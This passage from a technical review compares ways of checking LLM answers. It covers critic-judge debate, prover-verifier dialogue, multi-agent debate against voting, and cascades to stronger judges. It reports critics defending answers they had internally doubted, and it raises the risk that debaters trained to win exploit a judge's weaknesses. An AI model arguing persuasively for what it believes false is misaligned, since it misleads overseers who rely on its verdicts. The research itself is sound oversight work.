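In the successful pairings, judges that saw a critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. Using the critic's verdict alone would therefore have been about as accurate and taken less compute. Adding a weaker judge is worthwhile mainly when the stronger model's verdict can't be trusted on its own, the situation for which Irving and colleagues proposed debate.

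### A success and a failure in detail

The paper's main example of success comes from the Qwen3.5-122B pairing. The task is to print a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or "No" if no such tree exists. The sum is smallest for a star, where every other node is attached directly to the root. Its minimum is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. The candidate program tests only whether s is below n. For n = 3 and s = 3, it should print "No" because the smallest possible sum is 5, but it prints "Yes" and a tree with a sum of 5.

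The unaided judge traced the sample inputs and a trivial case, found no fault and accepted the program. After the debate, the judge traced n = 3, s = 3 and rejected it. Elasky and colleagues write that the critic supplied the 2n − 1 bound and the judge confirmed it. But in their printed transcript, the critic said the program was correct in its first statement and in both speeches, and the judge overruled both debaters.

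The critic's draft reasoning derived the bound and noted that n = 2, s = 2 would break the program. The critic then cited an instruction to keep its position and wrote a speech defending the program. The judge may have seen this draft, since the proposer responds to concerns about that input in its next speech. The printed example of a success on ARC-AGI-2 is similar. The critic noticed a suspicious copy of the input pattern in the proposed grid, dismissed the point and agreed with the answer. The judge took up the same point and rejected the grid. A critic's text can evidently help a judge even when the critic reaches the wrong conclusion.

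The failure comes from the gpt-oss pairing. The problem is to find how many grid points we must block so that no point within distance n of the origin connects to a point farther away. The right answer is 1 for n = 0 and 4 × ⌊n√2⌋ for larger n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The candidate program also prints 1 for n = 0, but for larger n it prints four times the smallest power of two that is at least n. Both rules give 4, 8 and 16 for the sample inputs 1, 2 and 3. For n = 4, the right answer is 20 but the program prints 16.

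The printed code contains a special case for n = 0, so the judge was right to dismiss the critic's objection that the program fails there. According to the paper, the objection was correct and the judge invented the special case. The critic reached the right verdict, but it had misread the program as printing 4n, and neither of the failures it reported, at n = 0 and n = 3, occurs.

The judge refuted that reason but still accepted a wrong program. The judge's table of tests lists the program's output for n = 10, 64, as the expected answer, but the right answer is 56. Calculating the answer independently for n = 4 or n = 10 would have exposed the error.

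These misreadings don't affect the macro-F1 results, which depend on hidden tests and exact grids. But they weaken the evidence for the second condition, because that evidence comes from a model's reading of similar transcripts.

### Rebuttals, the judge's prompt and a stronger judge

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict after a single critique as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, a single critique used about 31,000 tokens per problem and a debate about 60,000, not counting the tokens used to produce the candidate. With the two Claude models, a single critique cost $0.76 per puzzle and a debate cost $1.55. Rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters, but the study didn't test this.

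Elasky and colleagues reran the Qwen3.5-122B verdicts with a simpler prompt and with a larger judge. The table shows macro-F1.

| Judge and prompt | Alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

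The simpler prompt cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better without a critic. Under the original prompt, the judge had to trace an example, distrust the proposer's defence, name a failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

Elasky and colleagues think these instructions led the judge to reject good programs, but that can explain at most part of the gain from the simpler prompt. Only 3.5% of the judge's consultancy verdicts were false rejections, and removing all of them would have raised macro-F1 to about 0.73, short of the 0.774 reached with the simpler prompt. The simpler prompt must also have reduced false acceptances, perhaps because it left out the instruction to lean towards "correct".

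A simpler prompt isn't always better. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because the judge produced more unreadable verdicts.

With the larger judge, debate's advantage shrank to 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 points with the simpler one, though the 1.9 could be due to chance. This is good evidence for the first condition, since a better judge has less to gain from the same critic. A single critique still improved on the unaided judge by 4.6 to 5.7 points, even though the same model was then both critic and judge.

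Extra compute doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Adding a second consultant, which defended a different answer, raised macro-F1 by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-35B and lowered it by 5.6 for Qwen3-4B. But this isn't the same as using more compute to check one candidate, so several independent checks by the judge would be a stronger control.

### Testing a critic before using it

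Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before using debate on a new kind of problem:

1. Collect a small labeled set of candidates like those the system will check.
2. Measure the macro-F1 of the critic's agree or disagree decisions and of the unaided judge on the same candidates.
3. If the critic is clearly better, run short debates and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.
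4. Use the critic only on problems where both tests succeed.

The second step already produces the critic's own verdicts, so "use the critic alone" can be included as a third option without extra work. The paper suggests asking the critic for a minimal counterexample or another test the judge can carry out, and allowing the critic to agree when it finds no fault. The judge can be asked which single check would best decide between the proposer's account and the critic's.

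The labels need checking too. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the judge's false acceptance rate was 90% with debate and 30% without any arguments. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to ambiguous tasks and faulty tests. When a faulty test fails a correct program, a judge that accepts the program is wrongly counted as making a false acceptance. Their automated review later found at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

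Some problems don't suit a critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes maths problems where only the final answer counts. Models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could correctly refute the reasoning and still lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

The older experiments on debate gave mixed results, partly because they tested two different tasks. In one, the debaters could read a long passage, and the judge, who could not, had to answer a question about it from their arguments and evidence. Michael et al. and Khan et al. found that debate beat consultancy on this task. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the evidence against it, while an opponent has good reason to bring it up.

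Elasky and colleagues' review of this work reports that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. Some of the gain therefore comes from finding evidence rather than better checking. In two 2022 experiments, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge strong ones on maths, code, logic and questions about images, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

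Most LLM verifiers are given the problem and the whole candidate, so the visible-evidence results apply better to them. The hidden-evidence results are more relevant when a critic has read something the judge hasn't, such as a codebase or set of documents too large for the judge's prompt.

### A verifier that questions the solver

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) gives the verifier an active part through a method called Prover-Verifier Deliberation. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and backs its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. In most of the tests, the dialogue ended in rejection if the verifier had not accepted by its twelfth turn.

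The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The remaining questions can go to a stronger model or a person. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover.

| Method | Model calls per question | Answers reported | Accuracy of reported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call playing both roles | 1 | 63% | 83.9% |
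| Deliberation with Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 3 | 77% | 84.2% |
| The same, with at least one challenge | About 6 | 65% | 89.9% |
| Eight samples, reported if all agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% |

Deliberation separates good answers from bad ones. In the three-call version, the answers it withheld were right only 52.2% of the time. But eight independent samples did better than the stricter version on both measures, using about two more calls. The two methods work best together. On the 107 questions where all eight samples agreed and the stricter verifier also accepted the answer, it was right 96.3% of the time.

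The experiment has no control in which Haiku judges Sonnet's answer without a dialogue. In the three-call version, the verifier averaged 1.7 turns, so at least three in ten dialogues must have ended on the verifier's first turn, before any challenge. Much of the benefit may come from an ordinary verdict on a well-organised answer.

The method fails badly when the verifier knows too little. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the answers Haiku accepted from Sonnet were right 15.2% of the time, while those it did not accept were right 22.3% of the time. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, accepted answers were right more often than the others, at 59.0% compared with 31.0%.

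### Advocates with assigned sides

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DebateCV, a system that checks factual claims through debate. It gives two debaters the same evidence and assigns one to support the claim and the other to refute it. After each round, a moderator summarises the arguments and decides whether to continue. When the debate ends, the moderator chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence.

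The test used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations have reviewed. The table gives accuracy with the evidence that human fact-checkers used. The last column gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on the task.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 64.2% | 61.4% | 80.4% |
| Vote of three models | 71.2% | 62.0% | – |
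| Two models cooperating | 75.2% | 62.0% | – |
| Debate with a moderator | 75.8% | 68.6% | 83.4% |

With GPT-4o as the moderator, debate was 11.6 points better than a single model but only 0.6 better than cooperation, so most of the gain may come from having several models analyse the evidence rather than from having them take opposite sides. With untrained Llama as the moderator, debate beat the other methods by at least 6.6 points, but the debaters were always GPT-4o-mini, so Llama was reading arguments from another, probably stronger model.

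Training made a larger difference than debate, and these results don't establish that debate itself improves a trained verifier. The trained single model learned from correct examples, while the trained moderator had a second training stage that taught it to prefer right verdicts to its own earlier mistakes. Without that stage, the moderator scored 81.2%, only four more correct claims out of 500 than the single model. When the evidence came from an automatic search, it scored 67.2% and the single model 70.2%.

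Forcing the debaters to disagree also led the untrained Llama moderator to wrongly choose "conflicting evidence" more often, in 26.2% of cases compared with 12.6% for the single model. Two competent arguments can make a settled question look open, which is a good reason to let a critic agree. The moderator also made more errors in later rounds, though the claims that needed more rounds were probably harder.

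Advocates can help with pairwise verdicts too. In *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025), GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer in a JudgeBench pair before judging the pair. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 63.6%, but the comparison did not control for compute. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 75.4% without advocates, so turning on reasoning is the first thing to try for problems like these.

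### Do judges reward persuasion?

The most serious objection to these formats is that a judge may favour the better argument over the right answer. A one-sided defence does have this effect. Reading the proposer's defence of its puzzle solution raised Opus 4.5's false acceptances from 16.0% to 27.7% of all verdicts, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 13.3% to 18.3%. Both judges also rejected far fewer right answers, so their total error rates fell by 5 to 7 points. The defence made both models more willing to accept any answer, which helped overall because most of the answers were right.

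Weak judges may be especially easy to sway. Rebuttals changed 104 of Qwen3-4B's verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but its error rate barely changed.

Some evidence also counts against the objection. In debates with assigned sides, the judge often hears a case for a wrong answer, yet untrained moderators still did better with the debate than a single model did without it. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers, at least when only the debaters could read the evidence. If true claims are easier to defend against an opponent, skill in arguing helps the right side more.

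The five-pairing study can't fully distinguish judges that checked the critic's claims from judges that simply believed them, because its critics rarely objected to right answers. They did so in 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates, so a judge that always believed a good critic would have scored well. A false objection can also be hard to dismiss. In one case, a critic traced a correct program but skipped the line that updates a counter, and so reported the wrong output. It repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the missing line. A judge that can't run the code has to redo the trace to find out who is right.

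The debaters in these studies were also mostly honest. Elasky and colleagues let both models argue for what they believed, and Sedoc and colleagues assume a prover that defends the answer it considers best. Models trained to win debates could learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses in ways these tests would miss. The audit could easily include some critics that attack answers known to be right. A judge that defers to these critics instead of checking their claims will start rejecting those answers.

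## Debate among equal models compared with voting

In the formats covered so far, a critic or advocate argues and a separate judge decides. Models of equal standing can also debate among themselves and then vote. Du and colleagues proposed this protocol in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Each model answers the question without seeing the others' answers.
2. Each model reads its own last response and the others' responses, including their reasoning, and answers again.
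3. The models repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds or until they all agree.
4. The most common answer in the last round wins.

A panel of judges can follow the same steps with verdicts or scores instead of answers. ChatEval (Chan et al., 2024) uses debate to evaluate open-ended text. Hu et al. (2025) also had judges debate, and added a rule that ends the discussion once their judgements are stable.

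Most studies of debate among equal models measure how accurately the models answer questions, and only a few measure how accurately they judge a supplied answer. Results for question answering may not apply to verification. A model answering a hard question can learn from the other models of an answer it hadn't considered. A verifier choosing between Yes and No already knows both options, so it can gain only from the other verifiers' reasons.

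### Why the baseline should be a vote

A debate that ends in a vote will often beat a single model even if the discussion is useless, because voting helps by itself. Suppose three verifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If a debate among these verifiers scored 88%, it would beat one verifier by eight points, but the discussion would have lowered accuracy compared with voting alone.

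Real verifiers share many errors, which makes voting less useful. In the table below, each of the three verifiers is still right 80% of the time, but all three always misjudge a shared set of candidates. Their errors on the remaining candidates are independent.

| Candidates that all three misjudge | Majority verdict right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 86.9% |
| 15% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 80.0% |

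Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, describe the same effect with a formula. If K judges each have error rate ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

(1 / K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.8, three judges reduce this variance only as much as 1.15 independent judges would.

Voting can also make the hardest verdicts less accurate, because it amplifies whichever verdict is more likely. If each of three independent verifiers has a 30% chance of catching a subtle error, the majority catches it only 21.6% of the time. Voting can tolerate lower individual accuracy on questions with many possible answers, because the wrong votes may be split among several answers, whereas wrong votes on a Yes/No question all go to the same one. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that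 a large enough group of independent voters will almost always pick the right answer if it is the most likely one, even when its probability is well below one half.

### Debate and voting on the same questions

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks and compared debate with a vote over the models' first answers. In the standard debate, every model read all the others' answers. In the sparse version, each model read only some of them, and in the centralised version, one model combined them. The table shows average accuracy.

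| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Standard debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Standard debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised debate, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting had the best average with both Qwen and Llama, but Qwen's result depends on two maths benchmarks, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. On arithmetic expressions, voting scored 99% and two-round debate scored 76%. On the other five benchmarks, debate scored slightly higher than voting with Qwen (70.3% against 69.1%) and slightly lower with Llama (64.7% against 66.1%). With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within a point of voting on each of four benchmarks. The evidence that debate adds little to voting is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

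Only one of the seven benchmarks tests judging, by asking which of two replies people found more helpful or less harmful. Voting scored 48.7% with Qwen and 49.7% with Llama, while two-round debate scored 49.7% and 52.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so these models were too weak at the task to show whether debate helps judges.

The way a program reads the final answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. With an extraction method from earlier work, Qwen scored 67.0% on GSM8K with voting and 75.3% with debate. When Choi and colleagues told each model to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Some of debate's earlier advantage may therefore have come from answers the program failed to read.

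### Why discussion may leave the average belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of belief. Each agent gives every possible answer a positive weight and chooses an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After reading the panel's answers, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Every agent then reads all five answers, including its own. On average three of them are right, which makes the new weights 6 and 4, and the chance of being right is still 60%. If four happen to be right, the chance rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. In general, if an agent has total weight A and belief p in the right answer, and reads n answers from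 agents with the same average belief,

expected new belief = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, a martingale. A single discussion can move the belief towards or away from the truth, but the average change is zero.

In this example, a vote after the discussion is slightly worse than a vote before it. Before the discussion, the five agents' errors are independent and the majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average. But all five have read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together, and the majority is right 66.7% of the time.

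#### What would break the result

The proof assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This is true if all agents start identical and read every answer. The proof also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them.

Discussion would therefore help on average if right answers came with more convincing reasons than wrong ones, or if accurate agents held their views more firmly than inaccurate ones. Suppose one agent has weights of 18 and 2 on the right and wrong answers, and another has weights of 1 and 1. Their average belief in the right answer is 70%. If each reads both answers, the expected average rises to 74.1%, because the second agent changes its mind more easily.

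Using different models doesn't by itself ensure that debate helps. Choi and colleagues show that if all agents read one another and start with equal total weights, debate leaves the panel's pooled belief unchanged on average, even when the agents' individual beliefs differ.

The paper describes the agents' accuracy as roughly flat from round to round, which holds on most benchmarks but not on arithmetic or formal logic. One Qwen model answering alone was right on 81.4% of the arithmetic problems, while the five debaters averaged 54.0% in the first round the paper lists and about 49% afterwards. On formal logic, their average fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. In these cases, discussion seems to have lowered accuracy, which the neutral model doesn't predict.

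Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the debate towards right answers. In one version, a model kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions raised the accuracy of the two-round Qwen debate from 73.3% to about 76%, no better than the 76.9% from voting alone. Making every model keep a right answer once it had found one raised accuracy to about 82%, but this requires knowing the right answers in advance.

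### A test with judges

*SLMJURY*, by Laddha and colleagues, tests debate for verification more directly. Sixteen open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters judged solutions to problems from eight maths, science and general reasoning benchmarks. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, and the Llama model was also a judge. Each judge saw a reference answer and decided whether the solution's final answer matched it. A program supplied the labels. Every setup produced 64,824 verdicts.

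The best single judge, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time with at most ten output tokens. Laddha and colleagues then tested all ten three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, about 40 more correct verdicts than Phi-4 alone, and the worst scored 88.82%. If their errors had been independent, three judges with 89.5% accuracy would have reached 96.9%, so the judges must have made nearly all the same errors.

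Many of these shared errors may be errors in the labels. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text and makes up 31% of the items, all five top judges scored between 79.2% and 79.8%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense the questions require, but a judge that sees the reference answer only has to check whether the solution chose the same option. The models that wrote the solutions had no fixed format for their multiple-choice answers, so the program may well have misread some of them. If so, no panel could score much higher, and the test would understate the benefit of voting.

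#### How the debates went

Three judges first each wrote a verdict with reasons, independently. If they agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise, each judge read the others' verdicts and reasons, criticised theirs and its own, and gave a new verdict, for up to five rounds. If the judges still disagreed at the end, the majority decided.

The best debate scored 87.04%. The debaters were models with at most 4 billion parameters, though, while the voting panels used models with 8 to 14 billion, so the gap between 87.04% and 89.61% mostly reflects different judges. A fairer comparison is with the best debater judging alone, also with a reasoned verdict:

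| Debaters | Best debater alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, three copies | 87.81% | 87.04% |
| Phi-4-mini, three copies | 87.61% | 86.92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three copies | 79.91% | 78.01% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three copies | 76.37% | 75.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, three copies | 65.53% | 62.96% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 87.81% | 84.52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.96% | 83.89% |

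Debate was worse in all seven cases. However, the two mixed panels scored 1.0 and 1.3 points above the average of their three members, so debate was better than picking one of those members at random. The paper doesn't report the score of a vote by the same panels before discussion, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the discussion. For panels of three copies of one model, a plain vote would probably have scored about as well as the single judge, so the discussion is the most likely cause of their loss.

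Laddha and colleagues trace the damage to judges that gave up a correct verdict. In 35% to 40% of the cases where the three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first, a judge that had been right switched to a wrong verdict after reading incorrect arguments. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge facing two opposing arguments becomes less certain of its own verdict. They don't report how often the discussion corrected a judge that had been wrong, so the 35% to 40% figure alone doesn't establish that discussion did more harm than good. They see the same pattern in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn and colleagues' 2025 study of how debates fail.

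A change in the prompt may also have contributed. The first-round prompt told judges to look only at the final answer and ignore the solution's reasoning. The later prompts left out this instruction and asked judges to look for errors in reasoning, or for "flawed scientific reasoning" on science questions. A judge could then reject a solution with a correct final answer because of a bad step, and the program would count the rejection as an error.

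Reasoning had no consistent advantage on this task even without debate. Phi-4's accuracy fell from 89.55% to 87.17% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Of the 13 judges tested both ways, eight did better with quick verdicts on maths, and eight did better with reasoning on general questions. Comparing a number with a reference takes little work, so a long discussion adds little and gives the models more chances to make a mistake.

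### When discussion can beat a vote

*When Debate Helps* breaks down debate's gain over a vote on the same models' first answers:

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L

- H is the share of questions on which at least one model had the right answer but the vote missed it, and R is how often discussion recovers that answer.
- M is the share on which no model had the right answer and the vote was wrong, and I is how often discussion finds it.
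- V is the share the vote got right, and L is how often discussion loses the right answer.

For the three independent verifiers at 80% accuracy, the majority is right in 89.6% of cases (V), only one verifier is right in 9.6% (H), and none is right in 0.8% (M). If discussion starts only when the verifiers disagree, it affects the 38.4% of cases where the majority is right and the 9.6% where it is wrong. Because right majorities are four times as common in these cases, discussion is more accurate than voting only if it corrects wrong majorities at more than four times the rate at which it overturns right ones. It would break even if it corrected 40% of wrong majorities and overturned 10% of right ones.

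The study found that debate among newer models can sometimes beat voting at answering questions. It compared debates among four copies of a model with a vote over 20 independent answers, which used a similar amount of compute. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% accuracy and voting 71.6%. With the open model OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of Qwen's gain came from a single set of 60 questions about moral judgements, where it scored 50% with debate and 30% with voting. Without that set, debate's lead with Qwen shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

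A second test gives better evidence that the discussion itself helped. The researchers applied the same decision rule, a vote with a judge to break ties, at different points in the debates. Across four kinds of panel and five benchmarks, accuracy averaged 76.5% before any discussion, 78.3% after two rounds and 78.5% after three. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds, so there was little reason to run a third.

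#### Do right reasons persuade more than wrong ones?

The researchers also tested the assumption that agents ignore the quality of reasons. They took arguments for right and wrong answers from earlier debates, removed the answers, matched the arguments in length, and measured how each one changed a model's preference for the right answer. With both models and on both benchmarks tested, correct arguments moved the model towards the right answer more than incorrect ones moved it away. This difference allows discussion to improve on the models' initial answers.

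The asymmetry was slightly larger with a plain prompt to compare solutions and revise if needed than with the study's usual verification-style prompt to note the main agreement or disagreement. The ability to recognise a good argument therefore seems to come mainly from the model, not the verification wording.

This may partly explain why the studies disagree. Discussion was more accurate than voting with Qwen3-4B, but not with the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Choi and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which may be worse at telling good reasons from bad ones. However, Qwen3-4B lost accuracy when it debated as a judge in *SLMJURY*, so a model that gains from discussing questions won't necessarily gain from discussing verdicts.

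#### Choosing a varied panel

A panel can recover more right answers if its members are right on different questions. *When Debate Helps* added slight random noise to a model's weights to make many variants, then chose four whose answers complemented one another. Over five runs, panels chosen without labels beat ordinary debate by an average of 1.1 points with Qwen3-4B and 1.0 with OLMo-3-7B.

Assigning roles is an easier way to create variety, but the evidence for it is weak. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents roles such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer, voting scored 93.7% on GSM8K and a two-round debate scored 80.3%. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%, a difference of five questions.

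Giving a judge a role can change the standard of correctness it applies. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to act as a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, its accuracy with quick verdicts fell by 10.2 points. The accuracy of the stronger Qwen3-14B varied by only 0.08 points across six roles, which suggests the roles added little variety to its verdicts.

#### Letting a stronger model settle disagreements

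*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compared ways of ending a debate. Three, five or seven agents spoke in turn for up to five rounds on 100 questions from each of four datasets. Later speakers had already read the earlier answers, so the study has no vote without discussion, and its fairest baseline is a single model.

The dataset closest to verification asks yes-or-no questions about passages from contracts. On this dataset, three agents deciding by majority scored lower than a single agent, whether the model was Llama 3.1 8B (67.2% against 68.8%), Qwen2.5-7B (71.0% against 72.8%) or GPT-5-mini (80.6% against 83.4%).

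In another version, GPT-5-mini judged the debate whenever the agents disagreed after the first round. It scored each argument on eight qualities, such as logical structure and use of evidence. The agents then revised their arguments, and GPT-5-mini scored them again. If the same answer had the highest average score both times, the system chose that answer. Otherwise, it used a majority rule.

With three Phi-4-mini agents on MMLU, accuracy was 60.4% under the majority rule and 67.2% with the judge. With Llama 3.1 8B, the judge added only 0.4 points. On the contract questions, Phi-4-mini's debates reached 64.8% with the judge, compared with 83.4% for GPT-5-mini answering alone. The judge could choose only among the weaker models' answers, and it scored them on the quality of the argument, not directly on whether the answer was right.

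#### When to stop

Bilgin and colleagues also propose stopping once the agents' answers are concentrated enough. They measure the spread with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂(p),

where p is the share of agents giving each answer. With n agents, the debate stops when H falls below

maximum H × (1 − e^(−0.14n)).

For Yes or No verdicts, the maximum entropy is 1. A panel of three or five must then be unanimous to stop the debate, while a panel of seven can stop at six votes to one. With seven Phi-4-mini agents on MMLU, the entropy rule used 2,918 tokens per question and reached 63.2% accuracy. The unanimity rule, which continued the debate until all the agents agreed or the rounds ran out, used 5,768 tokens and reached 58.6%, so the extra discussion did not improve accuracy.

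## Choosing a format under a budget

In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 cost 277 times as much as JEV, so the main decision is which candidates should get the expensive check. The table lists a first choice for common situations.

| Situation | Format to try first |
|---|---|
| The judge can read the verdict off the text, for example by checking an answer against a supplied source | One-token verdict |
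| Matching a final answer settles correctness, and a reference answer exists | One-token comparison with the reference |
| The judge has to work out the result and has no reference | Reasoning mode |
| Easy and hard cases arrive mixed, and some of them have labels | One-token verdict, with uncertain cases escalated |
| A critic has beaten the judge in a pre-use audit | A single critique before the verdict |

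If there is no reference answer, a strong model can write one, but this saves money mainly when many candidate responses share a problem. On JudgeBench, where every pair needed its own reference, Subramanian found that a GPT-5.6 reference plus a small decision model cost $4.47 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $6.76 for GPT-5.6 judging directly with reasoning. For a problem with 16 responses, one reference and 16 JEV calls cost $0.0051, while 16 reasoned judgments by GPT-5.6 cost $0.0827.

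The relative cost of the two kinds of error determines where to put the line between Yes and No. If p is a well-calibrated probability that the candidate is right, accepting it has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of a false acceptance / (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection).

If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the verifier should accept a candidate only when its estimated probability of being correct is above 0.9. But a higher threshold can't make up for a verifier that ranks candidates poorly. Subramanian had judges decide whether 292 web agent runs had succeeded. With a threshold of 0.5, the small decision model Kev-4B accepted 88% of the successful runs, but its precision was only 65%, meaning that 35% of the runs it accepted had failed. Raising the threshold until precision reached 82%, the level of GPT-5.6 with reasoning,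 cut the share of successful runs it accepted to 29%.

### Escalating uncertain verdicts

In a cascade, a cheap judge evaluates every item. If the probability of its verdict is at least a threshold τ, the verdict stands. Otherwise, a stronger judge decides the item without being given the first verdict. For pairs of answers, Li and colleagues ran JEV on each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities before applying the threshold.

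JEV's confidence is a useful guide to which judgments to escalate to GPT-6. On the 4,850 public judgments, the two were about equally accurate where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9. On the 1,106 items where it was lower, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%. A cascade that escalated only those items (τ = 0.9) scored 90.2% at a third of GPT-6's fee. Escalating random items for the same money would have scored 89.0%.

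#### Setting the threshold

To set τ, we need a sample of labeled items from the workload the cascade will handle, with verdicts from both judges. We can then simulate the cascade for each threshold in a fixed list. For each item, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is the change in accuracy from using the cascade instead of the stronger judge alone.

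A lenient rule picks the cheapest threshold at which the average loss is no more than two points. Li and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, which applies the same limit to a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound:

average of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labeled items. If no threshold passes, every item goes to the stronger judge.

On 100 labeled pairs from PPE, for example, the cascade lost exactly two points at τ = 0.9. If it lost two items and gained none, s is 0.14 and the bound is −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.014 = −0.043. The lenient rule would have accepted this threshold, but the stricter rule selected 0.95, where the cascade lost nothing.

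With 100 labels, a single lost item and no gains would fail the stricter rule. If the cascade and the stronger judge never differ in correctness in the sample, s and the bound are both 0, but a true loss of 3% would still produce such a sample about one time in twenty.

Li and colleagues measured how often each rule fails by repeatedly drawing small samples from their 1,850 preference pairs, choosing a threshold on each sample and testing it on the remaining pairs. The lenient rule lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, regardless of how many labels it had. The stricter rule did so in about 5% of draws with 96 labels. With separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench, the rate fell to 0.6%. A shared threshold tends to suit the easier benchmark, which supplied most of the pairs, and to let through errors on the harder one. The samples came from the same pool as the test items,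 so the failure rates would probably be higher on new data.

Even without labels, we can put an upper bound on how much accuracy the cascade loses. Its verdict differs from the stronger judge's only when the cheaper judge is confident and the two judges disagree. If that happens on 1% of a large sample, the cascade is at most about one percentage point less accurate than the stronger judge.

If we know the price of a mistake, we can set the threshold from costs instead. Escalation is worthwhile when

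confidence < 1 − e − f / L,

where e is the stronger judge's error rate on such items, f is its fee and L is the cost of a wrong verdict. With e = 0.25, f = $0.012 and L = $1, the threshold is about 0.74. This needs calibrated confidence, and Li and colleagues didn't test it.

#### Results of the JEV cascade

| Test | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
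| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
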